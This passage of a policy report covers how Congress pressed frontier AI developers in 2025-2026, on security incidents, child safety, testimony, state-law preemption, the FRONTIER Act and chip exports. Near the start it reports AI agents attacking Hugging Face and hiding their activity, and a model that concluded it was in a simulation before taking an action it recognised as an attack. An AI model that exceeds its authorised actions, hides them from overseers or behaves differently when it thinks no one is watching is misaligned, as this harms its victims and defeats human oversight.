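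Anthropic gave some specifics, including that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. It began that review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Casar (2026), in his letter to Amodei, took the timing as a sign that Anthropic might never have found the incidents on its own. He also quoted Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, whose reasoning identified that one of its actions would be an attack if the environment were real, but then arrived at the conclusion that it was in a simulation. Casar thought Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions. It left out how often its models had acted outside their limits in the past year and whether it had told any government body.

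The companies had reasonable grounds for withholding the raw logs. A log of a successful attack may contain the method, stolen passwords or the victim's data, and the members had asked the companies to publish the logs, not share them confidentially. Those grounds do not explain why neither company gave a count of unauthorised actions, which would be of little use to hackers but could help a plaintiff or a regulator.

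The clearest effect of the letters was to draw replies, and they probably did not cause much of the disclosure. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, two days after Casar's deadline, but it had already presented its findings at the Black Hat security conference on August 6, before he wrote. Anthropic had disclosed its incidents on July 30. On August 31, it announced further investigation and an independent review by METR, which could be partly a response to the letter, but customers and officials were also demanding reassurance.

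Even those replies went further than the law required. The companies may have replied partly because the midterms were less than three months away and the senders might soon have subpoena power. A partial answer was also easy to give and avoided the bad publicity of ignoring 29 members of Congress.

### Other letters about security

Before Casar wrote, OpenAI had already received a request from the majority, which carries more weight. On August 3, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, announced that they had asked Altman for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). They were troubled that OpenAI had apparently failed to catch the attack in real time. In their letter, they pointed out that Hugging Face had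 already detected and disrupted the intrusion by the time OpenAI made contact (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

A briefing is easier for a company to grant than a public release of logs. The company can explain sensitive details in private and learn what worries the members. But the public can't tell how much the company disclosed, so a successful briefing could leave less of a record than Casar's unsuccessful letters.

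Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded more answers from Altman on September 9, after new reporting on how the agents had hidden their activity, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had asked Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg on August 10 to pause the development of new models.

OpenAI did stop some work, but the dates do not suggest that Sanders was the reason. In an interview published on July 28, Altman said the company had "paused training" after it discovered the attack. By September, according to Casar's letter to Amodei, OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. The attack alone is enough to explain both decisions.

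Anthropic had faced questions earlier in the year from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who opposed the administration's blacklisting of the company. In April he asked why it had weakened some of its safety rules and how it would prevent theft by Chinese companies, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). Anthropic publicly acknowledged that a release of Claude Code, its programming tool, had included some internal source code, but said no sensitive customer data had leaked. The statement did not address his question about the safety rules.

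### Child safety in 2025

The strongest evidence that Congress influences AI companies comes from the summer and autumn of 2025, when Republican and Democratic senators investigated what chatbots were saying to children and the companies changed their products within weeks. But the dates show that Congress was one of several sources of pressure.

| Date in 2025 | In Congress | Other pressure | What companies did |
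|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | | Reuters published Meta's internal chatbot rules | Meta said it had removed the worst passages |
| August 15 | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta | | |
| August 25 | | 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI and others | |
| August 26 | | Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI | OpenAI promised parental controls |
| August 29 | | | Meta announced new limits on chats with teenagers |
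| September 5 | | California and Delaware attorneys general wrote to OpenAI | |
| September 11 | | The FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions | |
| September 16 | Senate hearing on chatbots and children | | OpenAI announced a plan to estimate users' ages |
| September 29 | | | OpenAI launched parental controls |
| October 13 | | California adopted a law on companion chatbots | |
| October 28 | Senators introduced the GUARD Act | | |
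| October 29 | | | Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors |

Meta's rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The day after Reuters published the rules, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry and demanded documents by September 19. Meta had already removed the passages allowing these conversations after questions from Reuters, so Hawley's inquiry cannot have caused that change.

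Hawley's inquiry might have influenced Meta, which said two weeks later that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers. It also limited the characters that teenagers could use. The timing fits pressure from the state attorneys general even better, since they had written only four days before Meta's announcement. They can sue under consumer protection laws without waiting for Congress to pass a bill, which gave Meta a more immediate legal reason to act.

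**OpenAI.** The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on August 26. The company promised parental controls the same day, and on September 2 it said they would arrive within a month. Both announcements came before the Senate hearing. OpenAI launched the controls on September 29.

The hearing is a more likely explanation for OpenAI's September 16 announcement. Hours before Adam's father testified, Altman said the company was building a system to estimate whether a user was under 18. Teenagers would get a more restricted ChatGPT, and the system would treat users as minors if it was unsure of their age. The drawback was that some adults would have to prove their age to get the ordinary product. OpenAI almost certainly timed the announcement to the hearing, though it probably didn't start the project because of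 it.

Two of the state officials who had written to OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, also had more leverage over it that autumn than any senator did. They were reviewing its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company, and could have tried to block it. In September they said they were worried about children's safety, and when they cleared the plan on October 28, OpenAI made safety commitments as part of the agreement.

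**Character.AI.** On October 28, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Despite the timing, the company could hardly have planned overnight to remove its main product for a whole group of users. If it knew the bill was coming, it may have acted in anticipation.

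Lawsuits are at least as good an explanation. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go forward. More families sued in September. California's new law on companion chatbots was due to take effect in January. In its announcement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

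Character.AI's decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would react to a similar bill, because the company ran a companion service and was not a frontier developer. It was also much smaller and depended on the product that the senators wanted to ban for minors. Even a bill with a modest chance of passing threatened its whole business, while losing teenage chatbot users would have little effect on a company like Google.

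On September 30, Cassidy (2025), the Republican chairman of the Senate health and education committee, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about teenagers who had killed themselves after being influenced by AI platforms. Anthropic had far less exposure to this issue than the other developers Congress questioned. It already required users of its Claude app to be at least 18, so it had less to change, though an age limit does not keep out teenagers who lie about their age.

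Congress probably had some influence on the frontier developers here, mainly on when they made their announcements and how much attention the subject received. The evidence that it determined what they announced is weaker. To isolate the effect of Congress, an investigator would want an internal document from before August 26 showing that OpenAI had rejected parental controls, and a later one showing that it adopted them because of the Senate inquiry.

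Hawley had advantages that Casar lacked a year later. He belonged to the majority and chaired a subcommittee, Democrats agreed with him, and the White House had no obvious reason to defend chatbots that flirted with children. A senator would have all of these advantages on few other AI issues.

### Which executives testified

| Executive | What Congress asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Testify to the Senate Commerce Committee | Testified on May 8, 2025 |
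| Brad Smith, president of Microsoft | Testify at the same hearing | Testified |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Testify to House Homeland Security on December 17, 2025 | Logan Graham, who led its team testing models for dangerous abilities, testified instead |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | Testify to Senate Judiciary on June 23, 2026 | Neither had formally accepted by May 15 |
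| Chief executives of the largest AI companies | Testify under oath, as House Democrats requested on August 10, 2026 | The request went to Johnson, and was not an invitation from a committee |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Give a transcribed interview to three House committees | Scheduled for December 1, 2026 |

Altman's 2025 appearance was his first before Congress in two years, and the senators were mostly friendly and deferential, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025). In 2023 he had told the Senate that he supported independent licensing for certain AI models, but in 2025 he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). The executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and the computing companies AMD and CoreWeave all urged a hands-off approach,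 according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

Altman changed his position after Republicans won the White House and the Senate, but OpenAI's commercial interests and competition from China had also grown by then. Senators did not have to press him to abandon licensing, and the hearing mainly gave the industry a chance to ask Congress for what it wanted. Altman used private meetings the same way in June 2026, urging lawmakers to fund Commerce's testing and reject compulsory approvals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

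Anthropic's witness in 2025 was the head of a technical team. The committee wanted to know how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a hacking campaign, which Anthropic had disclosed in November. The team's head may well have been a better witness on that subject than Amodei, but lawmakers could not question the person who runs the company. Amodei had testified about AI regulation in July 2023, according to Palazzolo's *Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship*.

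In 2026, Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, invited Zuckerberg, Pichai and the heads of TikTok and Snap to a hearing. Axios reported that the hearing would cover AI safety and social media's effects on families, and that no social media chief executive had testified since 2024. The committee was still discussing attendance with the companies five weeks before the hearing.

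Nvidia is a chipmaker, not a frontier developer in the usual sense, but its case is a rare example of a company facing conflicting pressure from the president and members of both parties. In November 2026 its board restored Huang as chief executive after what it called input "from senior levels of the United States government". NBC News reported that Trump had pushed for this. At the time, Congress was investigating whether Nvidia had complied with export controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Republican chairmen said his return did "not erase" the national security questions.

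Nvidia's board did what the White House wanted over the objections of many lawmakers, but the committees still planned to question Huang. A spokesperson for House Intelligence said the reinstatement "changes nothing" about his interview, and Nvidia's general counsel was to follow him on December 2. The committees' Republican chairmen had subpoena power in November, which Democrats lacked. This episode is probably a better guide to what frontier developers can expect from Democratic chairs than the polite hearing of May 2025.

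### Asking the White House about the companies

Congress has also directed many of its questions about AI companies to the executive branch. In May 2026, 32 House members from both parties asked national cyber director Sean Cairncross to give more defenders access to tools like Mythos, even though Anthropic and OpenAI controlled the models. They also asked whether the government could help software companies fix the flaws these tools found, according to Axios.

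In August, after the administration had restricted Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach". They asked how officials decided that a model was dangerous, which agencies were responsible, what legal authority they had and what a company could do if it disagreed (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

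The senators partly took the companies' side. They argued that foreign customers would switch to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without warning. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price and the ability to adapt the models mattered more to those customers, though he agreed that unpredictable rules made things worse. The letter asked for clear standards, which OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted.

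The companies knew more about the voluntary framework than these senators did. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report that Gioino cites. A developer could therefore seek changes directly from the White House while senators were still asking what the framework contained.

Groups from both the left and the right also asked for the framework's release in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). It was still secret on October 6, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking officials how much influence the industry had over it. The letters required little of the companies.

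In late October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the top Democrats on House Judiciary and Oversight, sent another letter, this one to Trump, demanding that he preserve his official conversations with Grok, ChatGPT and Claude. They were investigating whether Grok had influenced White House policy, according to Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*. An official had said that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. If the White House refuses to hand over the chats, Democrats could ask the companies for them. A company would then have to choose between siding with a committee and siding with the president, and its privacy promises to customers would also be at stake.

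### What changes in January 2027

The same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas once they chair committees. Garcia is in line to chair Oversight, where Casar has a seat, and Raskin to chair Judiciary. In the Senate, Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which has long used subpoenas. Within weeks, Democrats could therefore formally demand documents on the nine matters that OpenAI left unanswered in August.

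A subpoena would also remove one of OpenAI's better reasons for withholding the logs, that publishing them would help hackers, because a committee can receive sensitive files confidentially. OpenAI might still argue that the request is too broad, or fear that the documents will reach people who are suing it. Most companies negotiate over a subpoena rather than openly defy it, though the talks can last for months.

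Frontier developers are less certain to be the main targets. Garcia told the people he planned to investigate to "lawyer up", but he was mainly talking about other matters, including the Epstein files, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Epstein Files Handling Faces Threat of Public Hearings* (2026). Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned investigations has categories for AI companies, data centres, Musk's businesses and the industry's ties to the White House, but its newest entries in late November were about Nvidia. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

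Investigations of the administration could still reveal a lot about the developers. If a committee subpoenaed Commerce's records on the Fable directive, it might learn what Anthropic offered to get the controls lifted. Records of the talks on GPT-5.6 could show whether officials threatened OpenAI or only made a request. Developers would have less control over what such an inquiry disclosed, because the documents would come from the government's files.

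There is little public evidence of how individual developers are preparing. King & Spalding reported before the election that companies were getting ready, but this is weak evidence because law firms have an interest in selling advice on how to prepare. Companies usually prepare in private by preserving documents, rehearsing witnesses and checking earlier public statements for mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to keep their answers to Congress consistent with what they tell the FTC, which is investigating overlapping incidents, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, September 2026).

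State officials will continue to make Congress's influence hard to measure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said on September 30 that his office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). If OpenAI releases its logs in February after a House subpoena, judging the subpoena's effect will require knowing whether Bonta or the FTC had already obtained them. The most useful evidence would be a document that only the committee had demanded, or a change that a company made after a hearing but had refused to make when the same members asked in August.

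## Do the companies side with Congress or the president on new AI laws?

Most large AI companies agree with Trump that federal law should override state AI laws. But on chip exports, Anthropic has sided with lawmakers of both parties, while Nvidia has worked with the White House to stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked Congress for safety rules that Trump says the country does not need.

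Congress has rarely had a single position for a company to support. Republican leaders mostly shared Trump's dislike of binding safety rules in 2025 and 2026, so a company that wanted such rules sided with Democrats and a few Republicans against the leaders of both branches. The branches disagreed more clearly on chip exports, where members of both parties voted overwhelmingly in committee for limits that the White House's AI adviser had criticised.

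### Overriding state laws

A developer has to follow the laws of every state where it does business, and California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the safety of frontier models. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would spare developers some of that work. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate softened it so that states that kept regulating would risk only their share of a $500 million fund, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

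The vote overstates opposition to the moratorium. Some Republicans objected strongly, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on children and musicians. But after her talks on a compromise collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from losing a recorded vote. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it in the Senate, voted to remove it.

The companies took different positions on overriding state AI laws. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman said he was not sure what a ten-year pause on state laws would mean, but that one "light touch" federal approach sounded great. Microsoft's Brad Smith also wanted the federal government to lead. Google had asked the White House that March for a national framework that would override state rules on frontier models. In a New York Times essay in June, Amodei called the ten-year pause "far too blunt an instrument"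 and proposed a federal transparency law instead. Anthropic also preferred one national standard to fifty different ones, but it opposed suspending state laws before Congress had written a replacement. In September 2025 it endorsed California's frontier safety law.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily share their models and knowledge with the federal government in exchange for protection from state AI laws. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had done its part by showing officials GPT-5.6 and limiting its launch, but it still had no protection from the states. Although the White House could ask for early access to a model, it needed Congress to preempt state laws.

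Trump tried to get around this with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the laws it thought most burdensome, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold from those states. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so in March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for replacing many state rules with a national policy.

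Officials also pressed state legislators directly, including Republicans. Axios reported that the White House sent Utah officials a letter opposing a Republican bill on AI transparency and children's safety, and spoke to lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee about bills modelled partly on California's and New York's. Tennessee senator Ken Yager told a committee on April 7 that a phone call that morning had led him to delete parts of his bill. It now covered "only chatbots" and no longer applied to a company just for being a frontier developer. Nebraska lawmakers narrowed their bill in the same way. A White House official told Axios only that the administration was eager to work with partners on the president's national AI framework. A source familiar with the matter said the bills had come up in broader conversations with state officials about the president's priorities.

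Frontier developers gained from these changes without having to publicly oppose a safety bill. It is unclear whether any of them asked for the calls. If they did, the White House was lobbying for the industry, and the companies' statements would understate how much they had resisted state rules.

By June 2026 OpenAI had changed its approach. The day after Trump signed his order on early access to models, Altman met Johnson, Jeffries, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Bernie Sanders, among others, to promote OpenAI's plan for federal oversight. Semafor reported that OpenAI now called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would base a national law on existing state laws, including a fairly strict Illinois law that Anthropic also supported. One person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were "getting out ahead" of federal preemption and that companies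 were growing impatient.

That suggests the states influenced OpenAI's position more than Congress or the president did. A company that already expects strict rules in Illinois gives up less by accepting similar national rules, and it gains a single standard. The failed moratorium had also shown that Congress was unlikely to override state laws without replacing them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

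Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, tried to write that kind of replacement. In June 2026 they released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined disclosure and outside audits for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

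On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning. The bill's duties increase with the developer's size.

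| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report with each new model; tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year, register with Commerce, and report regularly on risks from models used inside the company |
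| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Also hire a government-licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

The thresholds include a company's affiliates. xAI's own revenue would be far too small for the top tier, but SpaceX's rocket and satellite revenue would take the group past $5 billion. The group would be in the top tier if it had also spent $10 billion on AI.

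The annual audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards were good enough. If Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, writes a framework that requires one brief test before each release, and always runs that test, it should pass the audit. But a competent verifier should still fail it, because the bill requires safeguards strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

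The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Such a risk is hard to weigh against a model's benefits. A verifier would have to compare, say, faster drug research with a small chance of a large cyberattack, and two honest verifiers could disagree.

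These audits would have more force than the voluntary ones in the White House accord. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A breach could cost up to $1 million a day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost OpenAI as much as $365 million, nearly 3 percent of its reported 2025 revenue.

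The reporting duty would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, since "loss of control" of a model counts as a critical safety incident. OpenAI would have had to tell Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the incident had happened. State attorneys general could also request the reports and sue over violations, so they would still have a role under a federal law.

The bill would also bar large developers from building or running a frontier model unless they file a current disclosure statement and pay a fee. This registration sounds like licensing, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the bill sets no safety test for applicants.

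Section 8, the closest thing to a veto, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

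Anthropic would have had several of these protections in June 2026, when Lutnick's letter about Fable included no explanation or end date. But section 8 might not have prevented that directive. It would bar federal officials from using other powers to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, and Commerce had cited different grounds in export law. A provisional order could also have kept Fable offline for up to 45 days, when it was in fact offline for about 18. Developers would get a more predictable process in exchange for giving Commerce a clearer power to stop them.

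In return for these duties, section 9 would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to the summary, it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The summary gives no end date for the preemption, although in September Roll Call still described it as lasting three years.

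The bill combines audits with preemption of state laws, so a company's support for it would be ambiguous. OpenAI might want the audits, or might accept them to get preemption. A better test would be whether a company supports a bill with strict federal duties and no preemption.

The announcement of the FRONTIER Act quoted all six sponsors but named no company that supported the bill (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since then. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane appeared on a panel with Obernolte, which shows that OpenAI had access to the bill's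 author but is much weaker evidence of support than an endorsement.

### Safety rules that Trump opposed

In September 2026 the companies began warning about AI more forcefully than the president. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on September 12 proposing that developers slow down and adopt more safety measures, and that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slowing. Johnson answered that AI companies could stop work whenever they liked, and that Congress should not impose an "emergency moratorium". He also said there was "no consensus" among the companies on what the guardrails should be.

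Johnson had a point, since companies can agree to slow down without settling who measures the pace or what happens to a company that cheats. But legislators rarely wait for an industry to agree on its own regulation. Disagreement among the companies is also a reason for a law, because a developer that wants to slow down may fear that a rival will not.

Trump went further than Johnson. He called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He objected to new restrictions in general and did not single out audits. After the Fable directive, companies had little reason to doubt that he had some power over them. But that power depended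 on officials' choices, and a statute would also bind the next president.

Congress had several bills to consider. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring powerful models to have a "kill switch" and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

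Sanders and Casar proposed the most drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A company that endorsed slowing down had not necessarily endorsed this bill, because it could slow its own work and resume when it chose, while a ban would leave that decision to the government.

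The companies and the leaders of both branches came closest to an open choice on September 29, the day of the White House lunch. That day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, to pass a bill creating an AI safety board in the Commerce Department. The bill would require frontier developers to give the board new models at least 45 days before release and report security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz objected because he thought the bill gave the board and Commerce too much authority, and he wanted any federal standard to also deal with state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

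It would be unfair to say the companies chose Trump over Warner, because Warner's bill did not yet have a number and a request for unanimous consent on a contested subject almost always fails. But by signing the accord, they helped opponents of a binding law. When reporters asked Johnson about legislation that afternoon, he praised the industry's statement of principles and its "robust internal controls" and did not commit to writing a bill. Brian Schatz, a Democratic cosponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching record share sales would regulate themselves if doing so reduced their value.

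Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for some compulsory oversight before then. In June Anthropic said Congress should require developers to put their most powerful models through independent safety tests, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. OpenAI's plan that month included mandatory review of models, according to Semafor. Altman was also telling lawmakers to reject compulsory approvals. The two positions can be consistent, because a law can require a company to submit a model for testing and still let the company decide whether to release it. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted the government to be able to block an unsafe model.

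Even when the companies liked how the White House was handling releases, they also needed Congress to fund the government's model testing. Altman called the GPT-5.6 negotiations a "very productive process", but the Commerce office that tested the model had an operating budget of $15 million. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the office needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan. Altman's request that lawmakers fund the office helped both branches, so it was safer than asking one to overrule the other.

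### Chip exports

The White House and many members of Congress disagreed about chip sales to China, and companies took sides. Nvidia wants to sell chips there. Anthropic, which uses chips rather than selling them and competes with Chinese developers, says that advanced chips in China endanger national security.

In 2025 Congress and the White House fought over the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and Amazon's cloud business reportedly told Senate staff that it did too. Both companies buy huge numbers of chips and would have had priority over Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the bill would hurt the United States. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed from the annual defence bill, according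 to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Trump then approved limited sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its best line, Blackwell.

Lawmakers returned with three bills in 2026:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and some other countries for at least 18 months, and give Congress more oversight of chip exports.
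- The Chip Security Act would require technology that verifies where advanced chips are, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to equipment for making chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first bill 42–2 in January and the second 42–0 in March, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. The White House AI adviser had criticised AI OVERWATCH, even though a Republican chairman was leading the push for it (Lawfare). The Senate version also had sponsors from both parties, led by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, according to FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish think tank.

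Anthropic lobbied for these limits in person. Amodei met Warren on February 10, and afterwards she announced plans for a bill with Banks (Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026)). The timing does not show that he persuaded her, since she is unlikely to have arranged a joint bill with a Republican during one meeting, and Trump's decision on the H200 had already angered supporters of export controls. Amodei did give her a prominent ally in the industry the bill would affect.

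Anthropic had also asked for controls on more than chips. In testimony prepared for Congress, its official Tarun Chhabra called existing controls "insufficient" because restricted countries could rent computing power or use frontier models remotely, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. The June 2026 directive later restricted remote access to Anthropic's own models, much more broadly than Chhabra had proposed, so a company that asks for stronger controls may become subject to them itself.

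By July the three bills were in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to a news report published by Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026). The White House had by then given technical assistance on the text, according to Axios, which usually means helping lawmakers make a bill workable. Officials can do this for a bill they dislike, but it suggests the White House was no longer simply trying to stop the bills.

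The industry kept lobbying, and the trade group ITI sent the armed services committees a letter asking them to remove all three bills. Anthropic ended its ITI membership over the letter in September, Axios reported. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two chipmakers were lobbying the Trump administration to strip or soften the provisions. They were asking the administration for help with a bill that Congress was writing, as Nvidia had done successfully the year before.

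This time Nvidia was in a much weaker position. Lawmakers were investigating the smuggling of its chips and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation by US prosecutors. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang answered House members' questions for more than 11 hours on December 1 and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he told senators that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from the company, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

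The White House could help Huang get his job back more easily than it could protect Nvidia from Congress. Republican senators were among his harshest critics at the hearing. Warren said one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

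Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, approved adding the three bills to the defence package the same day. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that his was the last approval needed. By December 9, all three bills were in the House's final version, which The Business Times expected Congress to pass within days.

The Business Times says the new criticism of Huang pushed lawmakers to act. That is plausible, but the bills already had broad support in committee and had been in the Senate package since July. Scott also gave his approval before the public hearing, so Huang's answers there cannot explain that approval. The scandal probably helped the bills past the last obstacles and made it harder for anyone to defend Nvidia.

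Trump could still veto the defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign it because he wanted more military spending and money for the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). If West is right, Congress has found one of the few ways to impose a technology policy that a president may not want, and Nvidia's alliance with the White House will have delayed stricter controls by about a year.

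### Where each company stands

| Company | Overriding state AI laws | Binding federal safety rules | Stricter chip-export bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed the 2025 moratorium; prefers a strong national standard | Supports compulsory independent tests | Supports all three 2026 bills |
| OpenAI | Supports; since June 2026 wants a national law built on state ones | Supports mandatory review; opposes compulsory approval | Unclear |
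| Google | Supports for frontier models | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Has criticised the patchwork of state laws | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Supports a federal lead | Unclear | Supported the GAIN AI Act in 2025 |
| Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act in 2025 |
| xAI | Unclear, but sued to overturn Colorado's law | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Supports | Unclear | Opposed the GAIN AI Act; lobbied against the 2026 bills |

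A company listed as "unclear" may still have lobbied in private or let a trade group speak for it. A trade group's position is poor evidence of any one member's view, as Anthropic's departure from ITI showed. The table covers the aims of the safety bills because most companies' positions on the FRONTIER Act, the kill-switch bill and the superintelligence ban are unclear.

### Endorsing a law and working to pass it

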